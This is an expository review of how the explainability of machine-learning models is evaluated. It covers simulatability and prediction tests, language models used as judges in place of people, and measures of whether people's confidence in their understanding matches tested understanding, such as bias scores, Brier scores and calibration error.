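Yes-or-no answers are easy to check, but language models mostly write longer text. People can't predict the exact wording of a news summary, but an explanation may help them predict what it will mention. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method by breaking each explanation into small pieces of information, which for a summary might be "the key event" and "quotes". A new news article is simulatable if it contains all of the pieces, and precision is the share of them that also appear in the model's summary of that article. If an explanation has five pieces and four appear in the new summary, precision is 0.8.

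They tried this on summaries of news articles and on answers to medical questions. In the medical case, details about the patient had to appear in the new question, and suggestions had to appear in the new answer. Human annotators checked explanations by GPT-4 Turbo and found a precision of 0.81 to 0.89 for news and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical questions. Generality was also higher for news, at about 0.5 compared with 0.2 to 0.26. In a larger automated test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, precision was 0.66 to 0.93 for news and 0.46 to 0.66 for medical questions.

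Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models describe their behaviour better on tasks that depend on a skill, such as summarising, than on tasks that depend on knowledge. A small change to a medical question can change the answer completely. For example, someone who reports occasional chest pain during exercise might get advice about warming up, but different advice if they also mention a new high-caffeine supplement.

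Some of the difference comes from how Limpijankit and colleagues set up the tasks. They instructed the models to explain summaries in general terms and penalised any mention of the topic, so the high generality was partly a result of the instructions. For medical questions, GPT-4 Turbo broke the explanations into pieces correctly only 57% of the time, compared with 96% for news, and only 52 of the 90 new questions it wrote were simulatable. They conclude that their method suits summaries better than medical advice.

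The high precision for news also needs a baseline, because almost any decent summary mentions the key event, and people could predict that without an explanation. As a check, Limpijankit and colleagues had the model write outputs that followed its explanation, and precision rose to 1.00. This shows that the score is high when a model does what its explanation says, but it would take a comparison without explanations to show whether the score is low when an explanation tells people nothing new.

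The annotators in Limpijankit and colleagues' study checked whether each piece of an explanation appeared in one text and then in another, but they did not predict anything themselves. The researchers assumed that readers would expect exactly those pieces. This test can only show that an explanation would mislead someone who took it literally, whereas Hase and Bansal's test could show that a particular student had failed to understand the model.

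### Language models in place of people

Prediction tests with people are slow and expensive, because each explanation needs several questions and each question needs several people. Chen and colleagues therefore tested whether a language model could make the predictions instead. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. On the yes-or-no questions, kappa averaged 0.50 between pairs of people and was 0.49 between GPT-4 and people. On the task of choosing between replies, it was only 0.27 between people and 0.30 between GPT-4 and people. GPT-3.5 agreed with people much less on both tasks, with kappas of 0.34 and 0.06.

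Limpijankit and colleagues found something similar with GPT-4 Turbo. For news summaries, its average agreement with people was 0.61, compared with 0.54 between people. For medical answers, the figures were 0.65 and 0.74. Such results support using language models to judge what an explanation implies or whether a text mentions something. But when people hardly agree with one another, matching their level of agreement is a weak test.

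A language model may agree well with people on reading tasks and still not predict as a person would. Some of Hase and Bansal's students found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples by the time they had to make predictions, whereas a language model has all the examples in its input. It may also start with a different idea of how other models behave. Hong and Roth compared a weaker and a stronger language model as judges. Explanations improved the weaker one's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15, because the stronger one already predicted fairly well without them. The size of the gain therefore depends on the choice of judge, and it is not obvious which judge is more like a given group of people. Hong and Roth also note that language-model judges often just repeat the model's original answer, so balanced items matter for these judges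 too.

The same caution about chance levels applies to *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as judges of a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. In what the researchers call a forward simulatability test, the judges saw the model's forecast and estimated the size of its error, choosing from four ranges, instead of predicting the model's output. Given the forecast, the input data, feature weights and figures on the model's past accuracy, the judges were right 42% of the time. With a written explanation added, they were right 39% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

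Lukassen and colleagues take this as evidence that well-written explanations may not be useful. But 29 of the 60 forecasts had errors in the same range, so a judge who always chose that range would have been right 48% of the time, more often than the judges were in any condition. The judges may have been unable to do the task with any of the information they were given. If so, the test could not show whether written explanations help with a task that people can do.

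Language models are more useful for finding out whether an explanation contains enough information to predict the model. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) trains "proxy humans" for this by giving them the information a person would see along with the correct decisions. If a proxy can't learn to predict the model from an explanation, people probably can't either, but people may still fail where a proxy succeeds. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model's raw weights, which let a computer reproduce every output but mean almost nothing to a human reader. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend evaluations without people mainly for types of model already validated in experiments with people.

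A language model also can't replace people in measuring how well people think they understand a model. Lukassen and colleagues used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as judges and had them rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The average rose from 3.33 with the least information to 3.92 with the written explanation added, but these ratings don't show how confident people would be after reading the same explanations.

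## When does correct prediction fail to show understanding?

Hase and Bansal treat correct prediction as a sign that a person understands why a model produces its outputs. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) disputes this, because a person can replicate a transparent process without understanding it. The paper refers to John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for answering one string of Chinese characters with another. His replies make sense to Chinese speakers, but he has no idea what they mean. Similarly, someone with a calculator and a loan model's weights could reproduce every risk estimate without being able to say which applicants the model tends to misjudge.

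In Lipton's strict sense of simulatability, a person works through the model's calculations. People can't do that in most prediction tests, so they have to rely on some idea of how the model behaves. But they can sometimes give the right answer without knowing anything about the model.

### Shortcuts

The most obvious shortcuts are to assume that the model is right or that it will repeat its last answer. Neither shortcut works on Hase and Bansal's balanced items, and a screening test confirmed that their students knew the items were balanced.

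Balancing a test between a model's correct and incorrect answers doesn't remove every shortcut. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues asked language models, in place of people, to predict how other models would classify texts. The classifier was right on half of the items and wrong on the other half, so always giving the true label would score 0.5. Even when their prompts contained only a description of the task and the names of the classes, the language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets. They must therefore have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors without seeing any of its predictions. The same ambiguous texts may mislead both models, or some of the supposed errors may be mistakes in the labels.

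Adding explanations changed few predictions. In one test with the classes dentist, physician and surgeon, one explanation method associated "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "D.D.S.", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as signs against it. The average score was 0.712 with either method. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, and the language models could not easily solve the task themselves.

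Researchers can also hide the class names behind labels such as "Class_1", but that creates another shortcut. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that only named the predicted class, for example "surgeon". This showed the language models which label stood for which profession, and it beat every real explanation method they tried. They recommend including this explanation as a baseline and testing on more of the classifier's errors. They did not test people, who may be better or worse than language models at ignoring what they already know about a task.

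If a test overrepresents a model's errors, its score no longer measures how often someone would predict the model correctly in ordinary use. Suppose a model classifies 80% of film reviews correctly. Clara always predicts that it will choose the correct label. Dev predicts the model correctly on 90% of the reviews it gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong. Dev knows more about the model's mistakes and scores 60% to Clara's 50% on a test with equal numbers of both kinds of review. On ordinary reviews, though, Dev scores 78% and Clara 80%. Researchers can show both differences by reporting accuracy separately for cases the model gets right and cases it gets wrong.

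### Knowing the features but missing the output

People who understand a good deal about a model can also fail a prediction test. Someone may know that a loan model gives most weight to credit history and that more debt raises the estimated risk, but be unable to add up fifteen weighted facts in their head. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, had 1,000 people work out the predictions of models that researchers usually consider interpretable, and then how those predictions would change with the input. People's accuracy fell as the number of operations in the model rose. Some of them may have understood the larger models well but made arithmetic mistakes.

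One reply is to give credit for near misses. Another is to ask about the features directly, for example, which of two features counts for more, or whether raising one of them would raise or lower the risk.

Feature questions also have weaknesses. If the model is a weighted sum, the answers follow from the weights. For a neural network, the researcher has to choose a method of measuring importance, and different methods can give different rankings. People may also answer by reading the display. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* includes a task in which people judged whether a model complied with a ban on using certain features. Many of them learned to look for any nonzero value. This is a sensible way to check for a banned feature, but people can do it without knowing what the model does with its other features. It also works only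 if the explanations are accurate, and faithful explanations did best on the task.

### From prediction to use

People who can predict a model may still use it badly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and some people saw its weights while others saw only its predictions. The groups were compared on apartments for which everyone saw the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

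In the first experiment, people studied ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-feature model's weights guessed its predictions best, but they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights. Following it more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than they were. People who saw the eight-feature model's weights guessed its predictions worst, which fits what Slack and colleagues found.

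The last two apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not see them. The three later experiments used different conditions to test why.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Did visible weights make people worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment? |
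|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical American levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual; two-feature model only | Yes without the warning; no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights gave people so much to read that they overlooked the odd layout. They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. Someone who predicts the model well will have its inflated price in mind when making their own estimate. In the fourth experiment, people no longer guessed the model's predictions first, yet without the warning, those who saw the weights still did worse than those who didn't. Anchoring on their own guesses therefore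 can't be the whole explanation. The warning helped, which supports the idea that people had overlooked the layout.

People without the weights seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the unusual layout, so their guesses of its prediction were too low, but they were better at correcting the model. This comparison between groups separates predicting a model from noticing its errors, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues don't report whether the individuals who predicted the model best were also the ones who missed its errors. Noticing the error also took attention to the apartment, since someone could know exactly how the model priced bathrooms and not notice that there were three.

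*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a prediction test with real decisions more directly. The study used a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food, and was right 75% of the time. The AI explained its judgements with either four pictures of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

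In the first experiment, 183 people saw 24 plates with their true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time, whether the explanations showed similar plates or ingredients. In the second, 102 people decided for themselves whether each plate was above the fat limit. They were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations, and 74% with recommendations and explanations. When the AI was wrong, people who saw similar plates were right 63% of the time, compared with 48% for people who saw ingredients. The prediction test alone would not have revealed this difference.

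People's ratings were no better a guide to their understanding. In the prediction test, most people preferred the AI that showed similar plates. In the decision task, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients, though it left them worse at spotting its errors. Their agreement with the statement "I understand how the AI made this recommendation" did not differ significantly between the two AIs.

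Buçinca and colleagues think that the prediction test forced people to study the explanations, while people making their own decisions could accept the AI's answer without that effort. When 11 other people did the decision task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar plates, much like the people in the prediction test. Having to talk may have made them pay more attention. If Buçinca and colleagues are right, a prediction test measures what people can work out when they have to, which is some evidence of understanding but little evidence of whether they will use it.

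Buçinca and colleagues' prediction test was also weak. Since people saw the true fat content and the AI was right on 75% of plates, anyone who assumed it was always right would have beaten the average participant by 11 points. A balanced test might have found a difference. The test also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation helped. In the decision task, only 65 people saw explanations, and each saw just three of the AI's errors with each kind. Buçinca and colleagues report repeating both experiments with almost the same set-up and getting the same main results.

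Later work has mostly confirmed that explanations don't reliably improve decisions. Lukassen and colleagues cite two studies from 2021. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people accept more of an AI's wrong recommendations without improving the combined performance of person and AI. In the other, by Jesus and colleagues, people who saw LIME or Shapley explanations were less accurate than people who saw only the raw data. Lukassen and colleagues' own experiments used language models as judges on five tasks, including counterfactual simulation and spotting forecasts based on abnormal inputs. Written explanations improved accuracy on none of the tasks and seemed to make abnormal inputs harder to spot. Because the judges were language models, this is weaker evidence about people than the apartment and food experiments.

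### Understanding as a set of abilities

These results are less puzzling if understanding consists of several abilities, and a person can have some of them without the others. Many philosophers hold that someone who understands why something happened can explain it in their own words, apply the explanation to similar cases and say what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who has only memorised a correct explanation may be able to repeat it without being able to do these things.

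*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adopts a definition from Speith and colleagues, under which a person understands something if they have one or more abilities related to understanding. These range from recognising what a piece of information means to designing the thing itself. By this definition, someone who can predict a loan model's outputs understands the model, but so does someone who can only recognise that "62%" is a risk estimate. The definition is therefore most useful when a researcher specifies which ability they mean.

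*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, 2023) makes a simpler distinction between comprehension (knowing that something is the case) and enabledness (knowing how to do or decide something). Either can be shallow or deep. A person who knows that a loan model counts dependants but can't predict its decisions has some comprehension and little enabledness, and a prediction test would measure only their enabledness.

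Researchers have not agreed on what counts as understanding. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) notes that they disagree even about whether it requires a true explanation. It also suggests that understanding one prediction may differ in kind from understanding how the whole model works. Some philosophers add that abilities are a result of understanding, not understanding itself, since a person might understand a model but be unable to put that into words. Researchers still need something to observe, and abilities can at least be turned into test questions. The table gives an example for each of five abilities, along with a way someone might pass the test without having the ability.

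| Ability | Question about a loan model | How to pass without the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting | Will the model approve this applicant? | Assume that the model is right |
| Identifying important features | Does income or credit history count for more? | Rely on common sense about lending |
| Intervening | What would have to change for the model to approve this applicant? | Improve every fact about the applicant at once |
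| Explaining | Why did the model reject this applicant? | Repeat the explanation display from memory |
| Assessing | Should the bank follow this estimate? | Know about lending but nothing about the model |

Changing a model's inputs can expose a mistake that ordinary prediction tests miss. Suppose a loan model relies on applicants' postcodes and ignores their incomes. People with high incomes often live in the same areas, so someone who thinks the model relies on income will predict most of its decisions correctly. But that person will give a rejected applicant bad advice, because even doubling the applicant's income would not change the decision. A counterfactual item that raises the income and keeps the postcode would reveal the error, and so would asking the person what the applicant should change. To block the trick in the table, the researcher can allow only one change or ask for the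 smallest change that would reverse the decision.

To test whether people can explain a model's decisions, a researcher needs a list of the points a good answer contains and more than one person to grade against it. Asking for a reason would be one of the quickest ways to catch someone who wrongly believes the model uses income, and a follow-up question about a new applicant would show whether someone is only repeating what the display said. But grading is slow, and it penalises people who know more than they can express.

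### Prediction compared with its rivals

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) argues that simulatability, a person's ability to predict a model's output, may have a less clear theoretical basis than the approach of Kulesza and colleagues, which tests the accuracy of a person's mental model of how a system works. It also points out that prediction tests generally don't show people the whole model at once. Someone can do well on the cases they see and know nothing about the rest.

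Prediction tests have an advantage over the other tests because the model's output is the correct answer. The researcher doesn't have to choose a measure of feature importance or decide whether a written explanation is good enough. Error detection also needs an outside standard, such as the price at which an apartment actually sold. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented their three-bathroom apartment, so it had no true price. They could measure how far people departed from the model's estimate, but not how close they came to the right price.

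Error detection is the best match for what an apartment buyer or loan officer has to do, but it is hard to interpret as a measure of understanding the model, because the black-box groups did better at it while predicting the model's output less accurately. Feature questions suit someone who claims only to know which features matter, and written explanations suit someone who claims to know why the model predicts what it does. A prediction test remains the most direct way to check a claim to know what the model will do.

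A prediction score supports a claim only about cases like those in the test. Suppose a person correctly predicts a model's decision for 16 out of 20 applicants, chosen at random from a bank's files, without seeing explanations of its decisions. The best estimate is that she would predict about 80% of decisions on similar applicants under the same conditions, but with only 20 cases the plausible range is about 58% to 92%. The score doesn't show how well she would do on applicants from another country, on files altered so that income no longer tracks postcode, or on cases the model gets wrong, if the sample included only three or four of them.

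A researcher can call the difference between self-rated understanding and prediction accuracy a gap only if both measure the same thing. If the same person rates her understanding of "the model" highly, she may be thinking of its reasons, its mistakes or the applicants she sees every day. If the researcher instead asks her how many of the model's decisions on 20 applicants from the bank's files she could predict correctly, the researcher can compare her answer with her score of 16.

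## How does a bias score measure overestimation?

Suppose the woman who correctly predicted 16 of the bank's 20 decisions had expected to get 18 right. She would have overestimated herself by two decisions, or 10 percentage points, and that figure is her bias score. Researchers can also compute a bias score from confidence ratings, by asking people after each prediction how likely it is to be right, from 0% to 100%:

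bias = average confidence − proportion of correct predictions

A positive score means that a person is overconfident on average, and a negative score means that they are underconfident.

Suppose two users predict which of five risk ranges a loan model will choose for each of eight applicants. Both are right about applicants 1, 2 and 5.

| Applicant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
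| Prediction | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 37.5% right |
| User A's confidence (%) | 90 | 80 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| User B's confidence (%) | 20 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 37.5 |

User A's bias is 70 − 37.5, or +32.5 percentage points. User B's is 37.5 − 37.5, or zero. But user B was least confident about applicant 1, where the prediction was right, and most confident about applicants 7 and 8, where it was wrong. These errors cancel out in the average. User A has better relative accuracy, because A was mostly more confident about the correct predictions than the wrong ones.

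### Measures that ignore the direction of the error

Errors can also cancel out between people. If half of a group overestimates by 30 points and the other half underestimates by 30, the average bias is zero. The average absolute error ignores the sign of each error, so for this group it is 30 points.

Researchers can also average the size of the gap between confidence and result for each prediction, ignoring its direction and counting a right prediction as 100 and a wrong one as 0. On average, user A's confidence was 47.5 points away from the result and user B's was 52.5. However, people can get a better score on this measure by exaggerating their confidence. Someone with a 70% chance of being right each time will be 42 points off on average if they report 70%, but only 30 points off if they always report 100%.

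Squaring the distances solves this problem. Mengelkamp and Bannert (2010), in *Accuracy of confidence judgments*, give the average of the squared differences as an example of a measure that ignores direction, and cite a 2009 paper by Schraw for it. When each result is simply right or wrong, this is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

Confidence is written as a fraction, and the result is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect score is 0, and someone who reports 50% every time gets 0.25. Someone with a 70% chance of being right gets the best expected score, 0.21, by reporting 70%, compared with 0.30 for claiming certainty.

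User A's 90% for applicant 1 adds only (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, to the total, while the 80% for applicant 3 adds 0.64. The average is 0.28 for user A and 0.30 for user B. By this measure the two are about equally bad, and both would have done better by reporting 50% throughout. Splitting the score into two parts shows how differently they went wrong:

Brier score = bias² + variance of the errors on individual predictions

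The parts are 0.106 and 0.174 for user A, and 0 and 0.30 for user B. Lowering all of A's ratings by 32.5 points would therefore cut A's Brier score to 0.17, but raising or lowering all of B's ratings by any fixed amount would make B's score worse.

Expected calibration error is a common measure of how far a model's own stated confidence can be relied on. To compute it, a researcher sorts the predictions into groups with similar confidence, finds how far each group's average confidence is from its proportion of correct predictions, and averages these distances:

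expected calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of predictions) × |average confidence − proportion correct|

User A got one of two predictions right at 70% confidence, a gap of 20 points, and neither of two right at 60% confidence, a gap of 60 points. If each confidence level is its own group, the calibration error is 0.35 for user A and 0.30 for user B. With only two groups, one for confidence up to 50% and one for anything higher, it is about 0.33 for user A and zero for user B, whose ratings all fall into the lower group. With only eight predictions, the result depends on how they are grouped.

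Researchers also apply calibration error to people. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), the error was much larger for people's confidence in the models' answers than for the models' own confidence. *Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025) measured it for people's confidence in their own predictions of someone's income. The error fell when people could revise their prediction after seeing an AI's suggestion. Cau and Spano attribute this to people uncritically copying the AI's predictions and confidence. A low calibration error can therefore come from copying the AI's confidence, and the study did not test how well people understood the AI.

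*Measure for Measure* compared ten measures of this kind on the same data and found that two underlying factors fitted them best. Sensitivity is the share of their correct answers that people recognise as correct, and specificity is the share of their wrong answers that they recognise as wrong. If confidence above 50% counts as "I think I'm right", user A recognised all three correct predictions but only one of the five wrong ones, while user B recognised none of the correct ones and all of the wrong ones. The Brier scores alone don't show this difference.

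### Putting a rating and a score on the same scale

Studies of explanation displays seldom collect both self-rated and tested understanding as percentages. According to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, self-rated understanding usually comes from questionnaires and tested understanding from tasks. A researcher who wants to subtract three correct answers out of eight from a rating of 5 out of 7 has to convert at least one of them so that both are on the same scale.

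Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, converted both to a scale from 0 to 1. Their 70 participants, half of them HR employees and half job seekers, used a dashboard that showed how fairly an algorithm suggested vacancies to different groups of candidates. Afterwards they took a test worth 12.5 points and rated their understanding on four seven-point questions. For each person, the researchers computed:

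gap = (average rating − 1) / 6 − test score / 12.5

Someone with an average rating of 5.5 and a test score of 5 would have a gap of 0.75 − 0.40, or +0.35.

A rating of 4 out of 7 does not necessarily mean the same as half marks on the test. The median test score was 43.2%, so someone with that score who chose the midpoint of the scale for every rating question would count as overestimating by about 7 percentage points, though they may have meant only that they weren't sure. The rating questions also covered the dashboard's usefulness, which the test did not. Both the ratings and the test concerned the dashboard and its measures of fairness more than the algorithm that suggested the vacancies.

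The conversion matters a lot in Chromik and colleagues' loan experiment, where the average rating was 4.75 out of 7 and the average score was 2.66 out of 8.

| How the rating becomes a percentage | How the score becomes a percentage | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| (4.75 − 1) / 6 = 62.5% | 2.66 / 8 = 33% | +29 points |
| 4.75 / 7 = 68% | 2.66 / 8 = 33% | +35 points |
| (4.75 − 1) / 6 = 62.5% | Corrected for guessing: 13% | +49 points |

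All three versions show overestimation, but the largest overestimate is well over one and a half times the smallest. None of the conversions fits the descriptions that Chromik and colleagues gave their participants. People at level 1 thought they could name the features the model had access to, yet the first and third conversions turn level 1 into 0%.

People also differ in what they mean by a high rating. In *Information That Matters* (2024), only 4 of 24 participants said, before receiving any explanations, that they did not understand an algorithmic decision system well. Some of the others gave general reasons for their ratings, such as how much the media talk about AI. Converting their ratings to 80% or 100% would treat a sense of familiarity as a claim about test results. Schmude and colleagues suggest that what a person means by a rating can also change over time. If so, a bias score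 could fall after an explanation because the person's standard for a high rating has risen.

Some researchers avoid choosing a conversion by standardising both measures. They subtract the group's average from each person's rating and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how much the ratings vary. They do the same with the scores, then subtract each person's standardised score from their standardised rating. But both sets of standardised numbers average zero, so the average bias is always zero, even if everyone overestimates their understanding. Standardising shows only who overestimates more than the rest of the group. If researchers standardise later measurements with the average and spread of an earlier one, they can see whether the gap has grown, but the average gap at the start is still zero by definition.

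A correlation between people's ratings and their test scores can't show whether they overestimate their understanding, since adding a point to everyone's rating would not change it. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020), people answered nine questions about a fairness rule and got 6.2 right on average. Their scores had a correlation of 0.39 with how strongly they agreed that they were confident they knew how to apply the rule. The paper treats this as evidence that the test is valid. Researchers who compute a bias score instead assume that the test is right and that any disagreement is the person's mistake. A mismatch between ratings and scores can't show by itself which is wrong, so a study of bias needs separate evidence that the test measures understanding.

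*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* kept ratings and scores as separate variables, which avoids converting them to a common scale but doesn't measure the size of the gap. Participants rated their understanding before and after answering six questions, and the analysis used only the later ratings. Taking a test can make people aware of what they don't know, so a bias score may depend on when they give their ratings. A score computed from the earlier ratings shows what people believed after reading the explanation, and one computed from the later ratings shows what they still believed after trying to use it.

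The simplest remedy is to collect ratings in the same units as the test score, as Fernandes and colleagues did when they asked people to estimate how many logic problems they had solved. If a study has already collected seven-point ratings, the researcher can convert them to test scores in several reasonable ways, compute the bias for each, and report the range.

Some researchers planning new experiments on explanation displays define the illusion of explanatory depth as the difference between perceived and tested understanding. That difference is a bias score, whereas Rozenblit and Keil measured the illusion by having people rate themselves twice. A bias score also requires a test of understanding. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* estimates the rise in self-rated understanding quite precisely, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.43 points, but you can't compute a bias from that estimate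 because it includes no test score.

### The difficulty of the test

A bias score depends on the questions as well as the person, so the same user can look well calibrated or underconfident on one set of questions and badly overconfident on another. If the researcher had tested users A and B only on applicants 1, 2, 5 and 6, both would have been right three times out of four. User A's average confidence on those four is 75%, so A's bias would be zero, while B's would be −42.5 points. On the other four applicants, where both were always wrong, A's bias would be +65 points and B's +42.5.

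People tend to be overconfident on hard tests and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect. It happens partly because people can't tell exactly how hard a question is, so their confidence varies less than their results. Someone who reports about 70% confidence on every test will have a bias of −15 points on a test where they get 85% right and +25 on one where they get 45% right, even if their understanding of the model is the same both times.

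This is a particular problem when researchers include many of the model's mistakes in a prediction test. Clara, who always predicts that a film-review model will choose the correct label, is right on 80% of ordinary reviews. If she reports 80% confidence, her bias is zero. On a test where the model is wrong half the time, the same strategy and confidence give her a bias of +30 points. That figure is misleading unless she knew about the mix. Researchers can tell people what mix the test uses, as Hase and Bansal did, or compute bias separately for the cases the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

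The type of question can have a similar effect. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people explanations of simple models. For each explanation, people judged one statement about what it conveyed and one about what it left open, and rated their confidence in each judgement. For example, a counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would reverse a decision, but doesn't show which feature matters most to the model. People's confidence was about right for what the explanations conveyed, but they were overconfident when they read more into an explanation than it contained.

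A test made up only of the first type of statement would have shown almost no bias. The second type was harder, so the hard–easy effect could explain some of the difference in bias. But people who misread what an explanation left open were also more confident than people who recognised its limits. Both groups judged the same statements, so difficulty can't explain the difference in confidence.

Researchers comparing two explanation displays can give both groups the same items, so that difficulty affects both equally. If the displays lead to different scores, the problem returns, because the group with lower scores in effect has a harder test. *How to measure metacognition* defines bias as a difference in confidence when performance is the same. Users A and B performed equally well, so the 32.5 points between them reflect only their confidence. In an experiment, researchers can equalize performance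 by matching items to each person's ability until everyone is right about equally often. This shows who is more confident at the same level of success, but it no longer shows how much a person would overestimate on ordinary cases.

### Guessing and the highest possible score

Someone who knows nothing about a model will still get about half of the questions right by guessing if each has two possible answers. If this person honestly gives the lowest rating for their understanding, a researcher who converts that rating to 0% will find a bias of about −50 points and conclude that the person is underconfident. Someone who knows nothing but rates their understanding at the midpoint will appear to have no bias.

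In the study by Baer and colleagues, people predicted which of two classes a simulated AI would assign to a graph, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. With the two least accurate kinds of highlighting, people were right 54.4% and 52.5% of the time, yet 40% and 37% of them agreed that they understood the AI. Corrected for guessing, their accuracy was only 9% and 5% of the way from chance to perfect. These corrected scores are a better match for a rating scale that starts at no understanding.

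Percentage confidence doesn't need this correction, because a person who guesses between two answers should report 50%. Correcting both the confidence and the score would only scale up the bias. With five possible answers, user A's bias would become 32.5 / 0.8, or about +41 points. A confidence scale that starts at 50% would be unsuitable for a question with five answers, because people couldn't use it to report that they think they are probably wrong.

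The highest achievable score on the test can also be below 100%. Baer and colleagues drew their graphs with random peaks and valleys that could partly hide the pattern that decided the class, so even someone who applied the rule perfectly might have missed some items. If that person rated their understanding at 7 out of 7, the usual conversion would make them look overconfident. A researcher can check for this by giving the items to someone who has been told the rule and using that person's score as the maximum.

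Open questions make guessing harder. Verheyden and colleagues used them for six of their nine questions, and gave the multiple-choice questions at least four options plus "I don't know". Of the people who got one multiple-choice question right, 40% scored zero when they had to answer it in their own words. Some had probably guessed, and others may have recognised an answer that they couldn't produce. All of these people would have had a lower bias score on the multiple-choice version than on the open one. But open questions can underestimate understanding, because people who understand something may leave the answer blank.

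### Why the weakest look the most overconfident

A bias score includes random error from both the rating and the test, and the error from a short test is large. If a person predicts three out of eight cases correctly, their long-run success rate on similar applicants could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 69%. User A's true bias could therefore be between about +1 and +56 points. With 15 correct predictions out of 40, the plausible range for the success rate narrows to about 24% to 53%. Testing more people makes a group's average bias more precise, but it doesn't correct the error that comes from giving them all the same eight unrepresentative questions.

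The problem is worse when researchers use each person's bias score to compare individuals. Reliability is the share of the variation between people that does not come from random error. If ratings and scores vary equally, the reliability of the difference between them is:

reliability of the difference = (average reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

The more strongly ratings and test scores correlate, the more of the variation in the difference between them is noise, if their reliabilities stay the same. For example, if both have a reliability of 0.7 and their correlation is 0.26, the value Verheyden and colleagues found, the difference has a reliability of about 0.59. If the correlation is 0.5, the reliability of the difference falls to 0.4.

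Sorting people into types by their bias makes this noise look like a personal trait. Cau and Spano had 128 people make 20 income predictions each, and used a threshold of 5, apparently in percentage points, to classify them as overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They classified 90.6% as overconfident and 0.8% as underconfident. With 20 predictions, one lucky guess raises a person's accuracy by 5 points, which is enough to move someone near the threshold into another group. Lucky guesses can't explain why so many more people were overconfident than underconfident, though the difficulty of the task might.

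Verheyden and colleagues used the gap more cautiously, to pick out extreme cases and read their answers. Two people with high self-ratings and low scores gave superficial answers, such as explaining a choice with "because it is very clear". Two others gave fuller answers but misunderstood particular measures. One person with a low rating and a high score lost points by writing that they were not sure how to answer. Reading the answers helps distinguish people who misjudged their own understanding from people whose scores misrepresented it. For the rest of the analysis, the researchers correlated ratings and scores with other variables separately. Familiarity with fairness measures correlated at 0.51 with ratings but only 0.20 with scores, a difference that a single gap score would have hidden.

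Noise also helps to produce the well-known pattern in which the people with the lowest scores seem the most overconfident. As Koch describes, Dunning and Kruger reported that low performers in areas such as logic and grammar substantially overestimated how well they did compared with others, while high performers slightly underestimated it. They argued that people need the same skills to do well as to recognise that they have done well. Koch notes that researchers still debate how to interpret and measure the effect.

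Part of the debate is about regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. For example, 1,000 people might all understand a model equally well, each with a 50% chance of predicting any of its decisions. If each reports exactly 50% confidence, none of them is biased. On an eight-item test, about 145 of them will get two or fewer right through bad luck, and their bias scores will average about +28 points. About the same number will get six or more right through good luck, and their bias scores will average about −28 points. A graph of bias against test score would show the lowest scorers overestimating their understanding and the highest scorers underestimating it, even though they all understand the model equally well.

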